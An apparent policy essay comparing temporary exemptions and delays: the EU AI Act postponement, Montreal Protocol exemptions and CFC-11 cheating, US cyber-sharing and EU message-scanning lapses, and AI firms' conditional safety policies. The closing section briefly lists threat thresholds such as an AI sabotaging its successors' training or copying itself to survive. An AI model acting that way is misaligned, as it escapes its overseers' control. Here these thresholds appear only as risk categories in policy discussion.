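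Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. National governments approved it on 29 June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for sensitive uses were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and the duties for products start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

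Some duties took effect sooner. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned, subject to some conditions, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Generative systems already on sale by August also had until that day to start marking their output as artificial.

The railways eventually had to equip every line that the law covered, but the EU's postponement could leave some AI systems exempt long after the new deadline. High-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, provided that the company sold or put into service at least one copy in time. A recruitment system launched in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, although the public sector must bring its systems into line by August 2030. Frequent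 updates may bring many AI systems under the rules sooner, but the exemption gives companies that want to avoid the rules a reason to launch early and change little.

The duties now start on fixed dates, whether or not the Commission has standards and guidance ready "in due time", as the regulation's preamble asks. That keeps some pressure on the people writing the standards. But if the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in late 2027 whether to postpone the duties again, and companies will remember the 2026 postponement.

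### Would enforcement have done more harm?

For the railways, the argument against enforcing the original date was strong. A shutdown would have pushed commuters onto crowded roads and interrupted freight. Rushing the work was also risky, because a braking system that dispatchers and drivers can't trust may itself cause accidents. In the year before GAO's report, laboratory tests had found two defects in the onboard software serious enough to suspend trials on working trains.

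Congress could have given the railways more time without giving them all the same terms. The regulator had asked for power to grant extensions case by case and to require other safety technology on particular lines in the meantime. Some railways objected that the regulator had too few staff to judge so many requests. This was a fair objection, since it had 13 people for technical support and a single safety plan could run to more than 5,000 pages. Requiring other protection at the most dangerous curves would have been a smaller job, and the Philadelphia and DuPont accidents both happened at curves.

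The European argument for delay is weaker because nothing comparable to a national rail shutdown was at stake, and lawmakers could have started with the duties that least needed technical standards, such as keeping records. The regulation justifies the delay by the cost of complying without standards and the risk that countries would apply the rules differently. Those are real problems, particularly for small companies, and a duty that no authority can check may mostly burden the firms that take it seriously.

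The harm from the European delay is also much harder to see. The NTSB could examine a wrecked train and report that the missing system would have prevented the crash. Someone rejected by a biased recruitment system in 2027 may never learn of the bias, and is unlikely to lobby when the next deadline approaches.

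## Exemptions and cheating under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Farmers who relied on one of these chemicals won exemptions when their deadline came, much as American railways won more time. But governments had to justify the farmers' exemptions every year, and the amount approved for rich countries fell from about 16,000 tonnes in 2005 to less than three in 2025. The treaty also survived a serious breach in the 2010s, when emissions of a banned chemical rose by thousands of tonnes a year, largely in eastern China. No government left the treaty in response.

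### The yearly test for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil to kill insects, weeds and fungi before planting. Between 50 and 95 per cent of it eventually escapes into the air, according to *Methyl Bromide*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Governments added the gas to the Montreal Protocol in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that rich countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The United States had planned to stop in 2001, but in 1998 Congress forbade the EPA to end production before 2005, according to the agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015). This gave American growers four extra years before the exemptions began.

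After the deadline, a country could still produce or import the gas for "critical" uses. Under *Decision IX/6*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, a use qualified only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and users had no feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. The country also had to minimise use and emissions, draw on existing stocks where it could, and show that it was working on substitutes.

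An American strawberry grower who wanted the gas in 2016 had to start almost three years earlier:

1. In May 2013 EPA invited applications, and growers sent data on their use, the alternatives and their research.
2. EPA assessed each application and consulted the Department of Agriculture. In January 2014 the State Department submitted the requests that had passed.
3. An international committee of technical experts questioned the American government in March and published interim recommendations in May.
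4. The treaty's members approved an amount in November 2014.
5. EPA issued the final rule in October 2015. Permission to produce or import the gas expired at the end of 2016.

EPA rejected many applicants at the second step. Those rejected for 2016 included Florida tomato growers, California almond growers and the association of golf course superintendents. EPA found that all three had feasible alternatives.

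Members could not agree on the first exemptions at their 2003 meeting in Nairobi, so they held an extra meeting in Montreal in March 2004. The European Commission (2004) described the demands of the United States and several other countries as far-reaching. The British government told Parliament that the gas "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes the compromise as a "double cap", which limited use and new production separately and let stocks make up the difference.

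The United States received about 60 per cent of the first year's exemptions. The table combines EPA's figures for US stocks with the amounts in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which includes the expert committee.

| Year | US request (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | US stock from before 2005, at start of year (tonnes) |
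|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 12,994 |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 9,974 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 7,941 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 6,458 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 4,271 |
| 2010 | 3,299 | 3,235 | 3,064 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 1,803 |
| 2012 | 1,188 | 994 | 1,249 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 627 |
| 2014 | 442 | 442 | 357 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 158 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | – |

Over the twelve years the approvals add up to about 41,900 tonnes, as much as the United States would have consumed in 20 months at its 1991 rate. The international review reduced American requests by at most 19 per cent in any of those years, so most of the decline came from the United States asking for less. It nominated 17 sectors for 2006 and only one for 2017, for which it asked for three tonnes and received nothing.

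The approvals understate how much gas American growers could use in the early years. At the end of 2004, American companies held more gas than the entire exemption for 2005, although the test allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need. Each country judged for itself how much of its stock was "available". For 2013, EPA decided that none of the American stock was available, partly because it could not compel distributors to sell. TEAP warns that falling exemptions do not prove that growers have switched to alternatives, since growers may be using up old stocks. But by the end of 2014 the American stock was down to 158 tonnes, too little to supply much more use beyond the exemptions.

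The yearly review did not always reduce the amounts. Australia received between 29 and 31 tonnes every year from 2014 to 2023, and Canada received exactly 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. Canada received 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants in 2025 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, committed not to apply for 2026. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the phase-out of these uses is complete and that no new applications arrived in 2026.

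Neither the treaty nor American law set a final date for critical-use exemptions. They ended anyway, probably because each one lasted only a year or two and the ban would return unless the exemption was renewed. Applicants also had to justify their requests separately for each crop. A tomato grower who asked for more gas could not threaten anything like a national shutdown, as the railways had, and reviewers could point to growers elsewhere who had already switched.

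### The exemption with no end date

The treaty has another exemption for methyl bromide, covering the quarantine and preshipment treatments that exporters and port authorities use to kill pests in logs, grain and fruit. Quarantine treatments target particular foreign pests, while preshipment treatments take place within 21 days of export to meet official requirements. Governments left both out of the controls in 1992 because they believed there were no alternatives for such a wide range of treatments, according to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*. Countries must report how much they use, but they do not have to apply for permission, and the treaty sets no limit or end date.

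Methyl bromide use under the quarantine and preshipment exemption stayed above 10,000 tonnes a year for two decades (Ozone Secretariat, 2019). Some countries cut their use by a total of about 3,500 tonnes, but increases elsewhere offset those cuts. The Ozone Secretariat (2023) put critical uses at 40 tonnes and quarantine and preshipment uses at about 10,000 tonnes. By 2024, quarantine and preshipment use had fallen to about 8,000 tonnes. Atmospheric methyl bromide concentrations have fallen little since 2019, and TEAP thinks further declines are unlikely unless emissions from quarantine and preshipment use, or from unknown sources, decrease.

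An exemption without a yearly test also attracts uses that might not pass one. The United States classifies soil treatment for nursery plants as a quarantine use, while other countries treated it as subject to the ban and phased it out. American nurseries may have used up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009, more than a third of the country's critical-use exemption for that year.

The comparison between the two exemptions is imperfect because quarantine treatments may be harder to replace. They also protect forests and crops from invasive pests, so ending them carelessly could do harm. An exporter often cannot switch treatments alone, since the importing country chooses which one to require. India, for example, required logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before they arrived. TEAP accepts that some quarantine uses may have to continue for a long time, but it says that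 several alternatives for preshipment treatment, including heat, cold and other gases, work at least as well and are safer.

New Zealand cut its use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by tightening emission limits, which made it worthwhile to capture the gas or strip bark from logs instead. Some of the fumigation moved to India, which agreed to let ships carrying New Zealand logs be fumigated on arrival. Still, the size of the cut suggests that a lack of alternatives only partly explains why the world still uses methyl bromide.

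### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon once used to make insulating foam. The treaty required production to end worldwide by 2010, after which emissions should have kept falling as old foam and equipment slowly leaked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had instead risen after 2012. The increase was 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

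A year later, Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) traced much of the source to eastern China. It combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. It estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The uncertainty was 3,000 tonnes either way at one standard deviation, so the range at roughly 95 per cent confidence is 1,000 to 13,000 tonnes. The increase was therefore very likely real, but its size was much less certain. Another team, working from emissions of other chlorine compounds, also estimated 7,000 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 5,000.

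If the estimate of 7,000 tonnes a year is about right, eastern China accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Nobody has located all of the rest. Monitoring stations happened to be downwind of eastern China, but The Conversation (2019) notes that the global network has gaps, so a similar source elsewhere might have gone unidentified.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China soon after the 2018 report. The agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that they found widespread illegal use of the gas in the foam industry. Chinese authorities closed some illegal production plants. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes a year, around 10,000 below the 2014–2017 level and lower than before the rise. The timing suggests that exposure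 and enforcement worked, though the measurements cannot separate their effects. Foam already made with the gas will keep leaking it for years.

Unlike the Soviet tests in 1961, this breach did not set off others. A foam maker in Shandong that saved money with CFC-11 gave other governments little reason to allow the chemical again, especially since their own manufacturers had already switched. The culprits also seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law, so the Chinese government could act against them without reversing its own policy. The treaty would have faced a much harder test if the government itself had decided to resume production.

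The total ban made the cheating easier to recognise. Once CFC-11 had no large legal use that released it into the air, any sustained rise in emissions was suspicious. Methyl bromide is harder to police because illegal use can be hidden among several thousand tonnes of legal use, which is reported with frequent errors. Research published in 2024 found unexplained emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China, and TEAP says their source remains unclear.

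### Clever incentives or an easy problem?

The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, offers the best-known explanation of the treaty's success. Barrett argues that because no world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that members lose by leaving and outsiders gain by joining. In his account, the Montreal Protocol achieved this mainly through trade restrictions. The protocol's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the first controlled chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and later extended the ban to other chemicals, including methyl bromide.

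A simple example shows how such restrictions can change the game. Suppose that joining costs a country *c*, that staying out costs it *t* in lost trade for each member of the treaty, and that there are *m* members. Joining pays if

m × t > c

If c is 40 and t is 1, a country prefers to stay out while the treaty has fewer than 40 members and to join once it has more than 40. The trade restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game with a tipping point. Restricting trade also hurts members, so the threat works only if countries outside the treaty believe members will carry it out. Barrett argues that members have a reason to do so, because production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty.

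A minimum number of ratifications helps countries reach the tipping point together. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled substances, so early members did not have to act alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989. Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, it gave no named country a veto, and only a country or group with more than a third of consumption could have blocked it.

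Trade restrictions alone might have pushed poorer countries into a treaty that they could not afford to carry out. The Multilateral Fund pays for their transition to safer chemicals, and they also had later deadlines. By 2015 developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled methyl bromide use. TEAP attributes this largely to investment projects financed by the fund, individual donor countries and the developing countries' own governments. Four developing countries still needed critical-use exemptions after 2015, the last of them for 2023.

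The expert panels gave governments a shared basis for argument. The methyl bromide committee discloses its members' interests, reaches recommendations by consensus and publishes them. It had real influence, but the treaty left each country to judge whether losing methyl bromide would disrupt its markets, and the committee could not make a country release its stocks.

Sceptics reply that protecting the ozone layer was an easy problem. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them stood to profit from selling the replacements. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, and preventing skin cancers was valuable enough that the United States had good reason to act even if other countries did not. On this view, the treaty mostly recorded what governments would soon have done anyway.

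The treaty had 183 members by 2004 and later included every UN member state. We would expect such wide membership under either explanation, so it can't settle the dispute. Because nearly every country joined, few were left to punish with trade restrictions, and nobody can observe how many would have stayed out without the restrictions.

Methyl bromide is a better test, and it counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' view. It had few producers (EPA divided its 2016 allowances among only four companies), but it had many users, and their substitutes took years to develop. Critical uses shrank under yearly review, while preshipment use continued without one, even where good substitutes existed. The CFC-11 case also shows that a substitute can be cheap enough for most manufacturers and still leave some with a reason to cheat.

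Scientists, campaigners and Chinese officials found and stopped the breach in China. Barrett's trade restrictions help to explain why countries joined the protocol, but not why the cheating ended, because China was already a member and the import bans applied only to non-members.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Cheap substitutes lower the cost *c*, so fewer members are needed before joining is worthwhile. In the example above, halving *c* from 40 to 20 lowers the tipping point from 40 members to 20. Cheap substitutes also make a threat to stop trading more credible, because members can manage without the banned goods. The same restrictions would probably have achieved much less if refrigeration had been impossible without CFCs.

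## Temporary laws that let companies share or scan data for safety

Methyl bromide exemptions shrank partly because growers had to win renewal every year. When an exemption allows companies to do safety work, frequent renewals put safety at risk instead. Two such exemptions lapsed in 2025 and 2026. One lets American companies exchange data about cyberattacks, and the other lets messaging services in the European Union scan for child sexual abuse material. Legislators revived both within four months, but only for limited terms.

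### What the American law protects

A company under attack often has information that could protect others, such as the address of the website spreading the malware, but its lawyers may advise it not to share it. Customers might sue over leaked personal data, a regulator might use the disclosure against the company, and competitors who exchange information might be accused of breaking antitrust law.

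The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these fears. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies may share information about threats with one another and with the federal government if they remove personal information. The Act shields them from lawsuits and antitrust liability over this sharing, and exempts the shared information from public-records requests. The antitrust exemption makes the Act a rough precedent for the waiver that Dario Amodei wants for AI safety talks. The Act also overrides conflicting state laws and protects lawyer–client privilege, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

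The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated exchange under the Act. Its server sends warning signs of attacks directly to participants' security equipment. Participation is voluntary, and most of the data comes from government agencies.

The Act is a permissive exemption, but some of the sharing would probably be lawful without it. The department had started building its exchange under earlier legal powers. For many companies, the Act mainly removed doubt about whether sharing was legal. When it lapses, they don't necessarily have to stop sharing, but each has to decide how much legal risk to accept.

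### Four expiry dates in under 15 months

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. It has since renewed the Act three times, for less than a year each time.

| Start of term | Expiry date | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 30 September 2025 | Almost ten years | Six-week lapse |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 11 weeks | Four-day lapse |
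| 3 February 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Eight months | Another extension |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Ten weeks | Undecided on 5 December |

The Act first lapsed because of a dispute unrelated to it. Legislators had attached a short extension to a government funding bill, and when that bill failed in the Senate, much of the government shut down and the Act expired. The bill that reopened the government also revived the Act until the end of January, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025). The February extension was also part of a spending law. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension was too.

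The February law applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it also protected companies that had shared data during the two lapses. But a company deciding whether to share data in October 2025 could not know that Congress would make the protection retroactive. Retroactive protection also comes too late for anyone who needed a warning that a cautious company withheld.

### How one senator held up a popular law

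The White House wanted a ten-year renewal with no other changes. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to extend the Act until 2035. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November 2026 to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of that bill included one, but the Senate version did not.

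The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wanted a long renewal to include an amendment limiting the government's contacts with social media companies. Paul said the amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

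Paul's complaint was largely about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the acronym CISA with the Act. He objected to the agency's efforts under President Joe Biden to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work had restricted free speech, and the Trump administration said it had cracked down on the work. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act.

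Paul may have seen the Act as his best chance to get the speech amendment passed. If he believed that officials had suppressed lawful speech, he had a serious reason to want new limits, and he could refuse to move a bill that many others needed. He cancelled a committee session at which Peters expected a vote on renewal. Peters and colleagues then repeatedly asked the full Senate to pass a ten-year extension by quick voice vote, as The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) describes. Paul blocked this by objecting, as any single senator can.

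The Act's popularity may even have made it more useful to him. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a blocker gains *D* if the others accept a demand, that they do so with probability *q*, and that otherwise the exemption lapses at a cost *b* to the blocker, in blame or in actual harm. Holding out pays if

q × D > (1 − q) × b

If the blocker gains 10 when its demand is met and loses 40 when the law lapses, holding out is worthwhile only when the others are more than 80 per cent likely to give in. If Congress can be expected to pass a short extension whenever talks fail, the blocker's loss falls to 2, and holding out is worthwhile when that probability is above about 17 per cent. The extension also puts less pressure on the others to settle, so they are probably less likely to give in, but the blocker loses little by waiting and can ask again at the next deadline.

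These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Paul's office knows how he weighed the downsides. But the calculation fits what happened. Short extensions kept most of the protection in place, and neither side conceded on a long extension. Starks wrote in November that new committee leadership could change the position in 2027, but the Act was due to expire before then.

### Did companies stop sharing?

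Nobody has published a measurement of how much sharing the lapses prevented. The best evidence is what people who run sharing programmes told reporters, and most of those people said the immediate effect was small.

About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, told The Record that sharing between government and industry was "holding steady" and that it depended on working relationships and operational need. But he called the Act "core and critical" to the agency's work and worried about what companies would decide once the shutdown ended.

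Errol Weiss is the security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health organisations exchange threat data. He saw almost no effect from the lapse on sharing among members, but he did see less willingness to share with the federal government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* (2025). He also thought federal agencies were sharing less in return, partly because of the lapse and partly because staff cuts had removed people whom companies knew and trusted, though nobody has separated the effects of the two.

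By October 2026 Michael Daniel, who leads a similar group called the Cyber Threat Alliance, had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from joining in or sharing more. This effect would be easy to miss, because a company that never starts sharing doesn't cause a drop in the figures.

These accounts are much milder than CyberScoop's headline, *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025). All three speakers wanted Congress to renew the Act, so they had little reason to play down the damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) had warned only that the loss of protection might discourage sharing.

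Two short lapses are a poor guide to what would happen if the law ended permanently. Senators had already introduced a bill in October 2025 to protect companies retroactively, so a company could reasonably risk assuming that the law would return. It might be much less willing to take that risk after a year without protection.

The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) argues that losing the act would matter less than supporters claim, because the government's automated exchange does not meet its objectives. That is a good reason to doubt the exchange, but a weaker argument against the act's legal protections, which also cover companies that share directly with one another.

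The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the repeated extensions also undermine the certainty that companies and government need to modernise information sharing. The Act does not specifically address AI, and its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or devices such as home routers. Daniel wants a medium-term renewal of the current text so that legislators have time to update it. They are unlikely to make much progress on what the Act should cover until they agree on how long it should last.

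### Europe's exemption for scanning messages

The European exemption suspends a much clearer prohibition. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, but for years it did not cover most messaging apps and webmail. Companies scanned these services for known abuse images by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with a database. On 21 December 2020, new telecoms rules brought the services under the directive before the EU had finished an exemption.

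Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and some others said they would continue. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects the companies' reports, found that reports concerning the EU fell by more than half over the following months.

That fall in reports is the clearest evidence from either exemption that a lapse can quickly reduce a safety activity. It does not show how many fewer children the police could help, because several reports may concern copies of the same image, and Facebook had supplied most of the world's reports, so its decision alone could change the total greatly.

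The exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, took effect in August 2021 and was due to last three years. It allowed scanning but did not require it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would also have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Governments and the European Parliament could not settle that law in time, so in February 2024 their negotiators agreed to extend the exemption until 3 April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2024).

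### The second gap, from April to July 2026

The Commission then proposed another extension, to April 2028. In January 2026 the member states' ambassadors backed it without substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States approve extension of derogation from ePrivacy directive* (2026). Parliament wanted a shorter extension, to August 2027, with tighter limits. Under its proposal, companies could look for new abuse images or for grooming (adults approaching children for sexual purposes) only after a concrete report, for example from a user.

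The negotiations failed on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The totals do not show how many members wanted scanning to end and how many objected only to the terms. The exemption expired on 3 April.

Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, had expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that the agency relies on such material in criminal investigations. Her warning was a forecast made before the gap began, so it does not show how large the effect was. EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) describes the law that ended the gap as allowing companies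 to "resume" scanning, but that word does not show which companies had stopped.

Member states revived the exemption by taking the proposal to a second reading, a plan that Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) reported in June. Parliament has less power to block a text at that stage. At first reading, a simple majority of the votes cast was enough to reject the extension. At second reading, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, to reject or amend the governments' text, so the 311 votes cast against the extension in March would not have been enough. If Parliament does nothing within three months, the governments' text becomes law.

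On 9 July, Parliament used its remaining power to amend the text, as the Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) records. It dropped its demand for court approval and asked only that the exemption exclude encrypted messages, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Governments accepted this on 23 July. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028.

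### Why critics saw expiry as a safeguard

Supporters saw the lapse as removing a protection for children, while critics saw it as restoring everyone's right to communicate without a company or the state checking what they write. These critics see the scanning exemption as relaxing a protection, just as critics of risky virus research saw exemptions from the 2014 pause.

People who take child abuse seriously can still object to voluntary scanning. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before intercepting their messages, but voluntary scanning checks the messages of people nobody suspects, and a private company decides whether to do it. A representative of the German civil society group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's own assessment reaches no clear conclusion on whether mass scanning is proportionate. The lead negotiator for Parliament's Greens argues that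 provisions allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court. Both arguments appear in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an account of the current negotiations.

Errors also matter more when a system checks everyone. Suppose a service scans 100 million messages a day, and one in a million contains abuse material not yet in any database. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these messages and wrongly flags one innocent message in 10,000 would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. Company staff might then look through thousands of private family photographs, or pass some of them to the police.

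These figures are illustrative. The problem is much smaller for known images, because fingerprint matching rarely confuses two different pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, calls such matching effective and privacy-preserving. This supports treating known images differently from new images and grooming, as Parliament proposed. But some people object to any inspection of private messages without suspicion, however accurate it is.

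Supporters of wider scanning reply that a database of known images cannot identify a child whose abuse has only just begun. A coalition of child rights groups wants the permanent law to let companies look for every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Part of the harm from limiting scanning to known images therefore falls on children whom nobody has found yet. Targeted searches would reach some of them, but only after somebody makes a report.

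Excluding encrypted messages from the exemption protects the confidentiality of a large amount of communication, but it also lets a company take its service out of the exemption by encrypting it. Some proposals would get around encryption by scanning messages on the user's device before they are sent. Security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. The German news site netzpolitik concludes that the exclusion of encrypted messages should also rule out scanning on the device.

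### Who could block renewal, and what the extensions changed

| | American sharing law | European scanning exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who blocked renewal | One committee chair blocked a long renewal, and a funding dispute stopped a short one | A majority of those voting in Parliament |
| What returned at expiry | Legal uncertainty about sharing | A general ban on monitoring private messages |
| Longest gap | Six weeks | More than seven months, from December 2020 |
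| What companies did | Apparently continued to share, though less willingly with government | In the first gap, Facebook stopped scanning and others continued |
| Current expiry | 11 December 2026 | 3 April 2028 |

A temporary exemption that permits an activity can lapse even when most legislators support the activity, because they may still fail to agree on a renewal. In Washington, Paul wanted something in return for a long extension, and the short extensions depended on budget bills that could fail for unrelated reasons. In Brussels, some of the people whose votes mattered preferred expiry to an extension on the governments' terms, so warnings about the deadline gave them little reason to compromise.

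The American and European problems need different responses. Separating the American law from government funding would remove one cause of lapses, though Paul or his successor could still block a long renewal. The European exemption needed narrower terms, because a better-timed vote would not have satisfied members who thought that scanning everyone's messages was wrong.

Europe's experience gives some support to the idea that extensions reduce pressure for a permanent law. Negotiations between governments and Parliament on the permanent law began only in December 2025, more than three years after the Commission proposed it and four months before the exemption was due to expire. But governments also disagree about what companies should be allowed to search for, and a firmer deadline would not have changed that. According to a German diplomatic cable from 18 November 2026, at least nine governments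 want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches for known images only.

Letting the exemption lapse also failed to produce a permanent law, and led instead to another temporary one in less than four months. The gap may still have helped the critics, since governments that had wanted to extend the exemption unchanged accepted an explicit exclusion for encrypted messages. Negotiators have also provisionally agreed to keep encrypted messages out of the permanent law, which France's representative describes as a concession to Parliament.

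The next round of talks is set for 8 December 2026. Parliament still wants searches to be approved in advance, target specific users and cover only known images. If the talks fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028. But according to the cable, the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty still keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

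## AI companies' safety commitments that depend on competitors

AI companies' safety commitments don't need legislators to renew them, as permissions to share threat data or scan messages do, but the companies can rewrite their commitments whenever they like. Most leading developers have published a frontier safety policy, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless it has filters that are hard to get around.

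An AI company may make a conditional commitment, promising to delay a dangerous model only if its rivals are equally careful. Or it may reserve the right to lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written clauses of one kind or the other.

### How Anthropic's promise to stop became conditional

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), summarized the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the pledge. Some critics say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company to stop alone if necessary.

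Mengesha notes that by then the pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without them. Mengesha likes that the clause was public and conditional, but counts it as a relaxation because it did nothing to reduce the harm from the careless developer.

Anthropic also loosened some of its rules for reasons unrelated to competitors. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. In October 2024, the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and lengthened the time between full evaluations from three months to as much as six. In May 2025, it decided that its main security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It gave technical reasons for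 each change, and some are reasonable. For instance, testing every three months had left staff too little time to improve the tests. The company also added new thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

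GovAI, an AI governance research group, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. The group's initial reaction was still "rather negative". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but credited it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

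In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in situations that the policy did not cover. Under the July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the company would "strongly consider" pausing in those situations, which commits it to very little.

### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic's 2026 policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately lists what it thinks every developer should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it unilaterally.

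| Capability of the AI system | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend its present protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
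| Could sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the system's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring | Strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automates AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and external review | Strong argument that neither hostile states, malicious employees nor the system itself will cause a catastrophe |

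Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own in the first and third rows, but does not guarantee this. It states no such expectation for the new weapons or for automated research. The recommended security for both is roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, a level meant to withstand most operations by the world's most capable attackers. The two lists therefore differ most where the safeguards would cost the most and a mistake could do the most harm.

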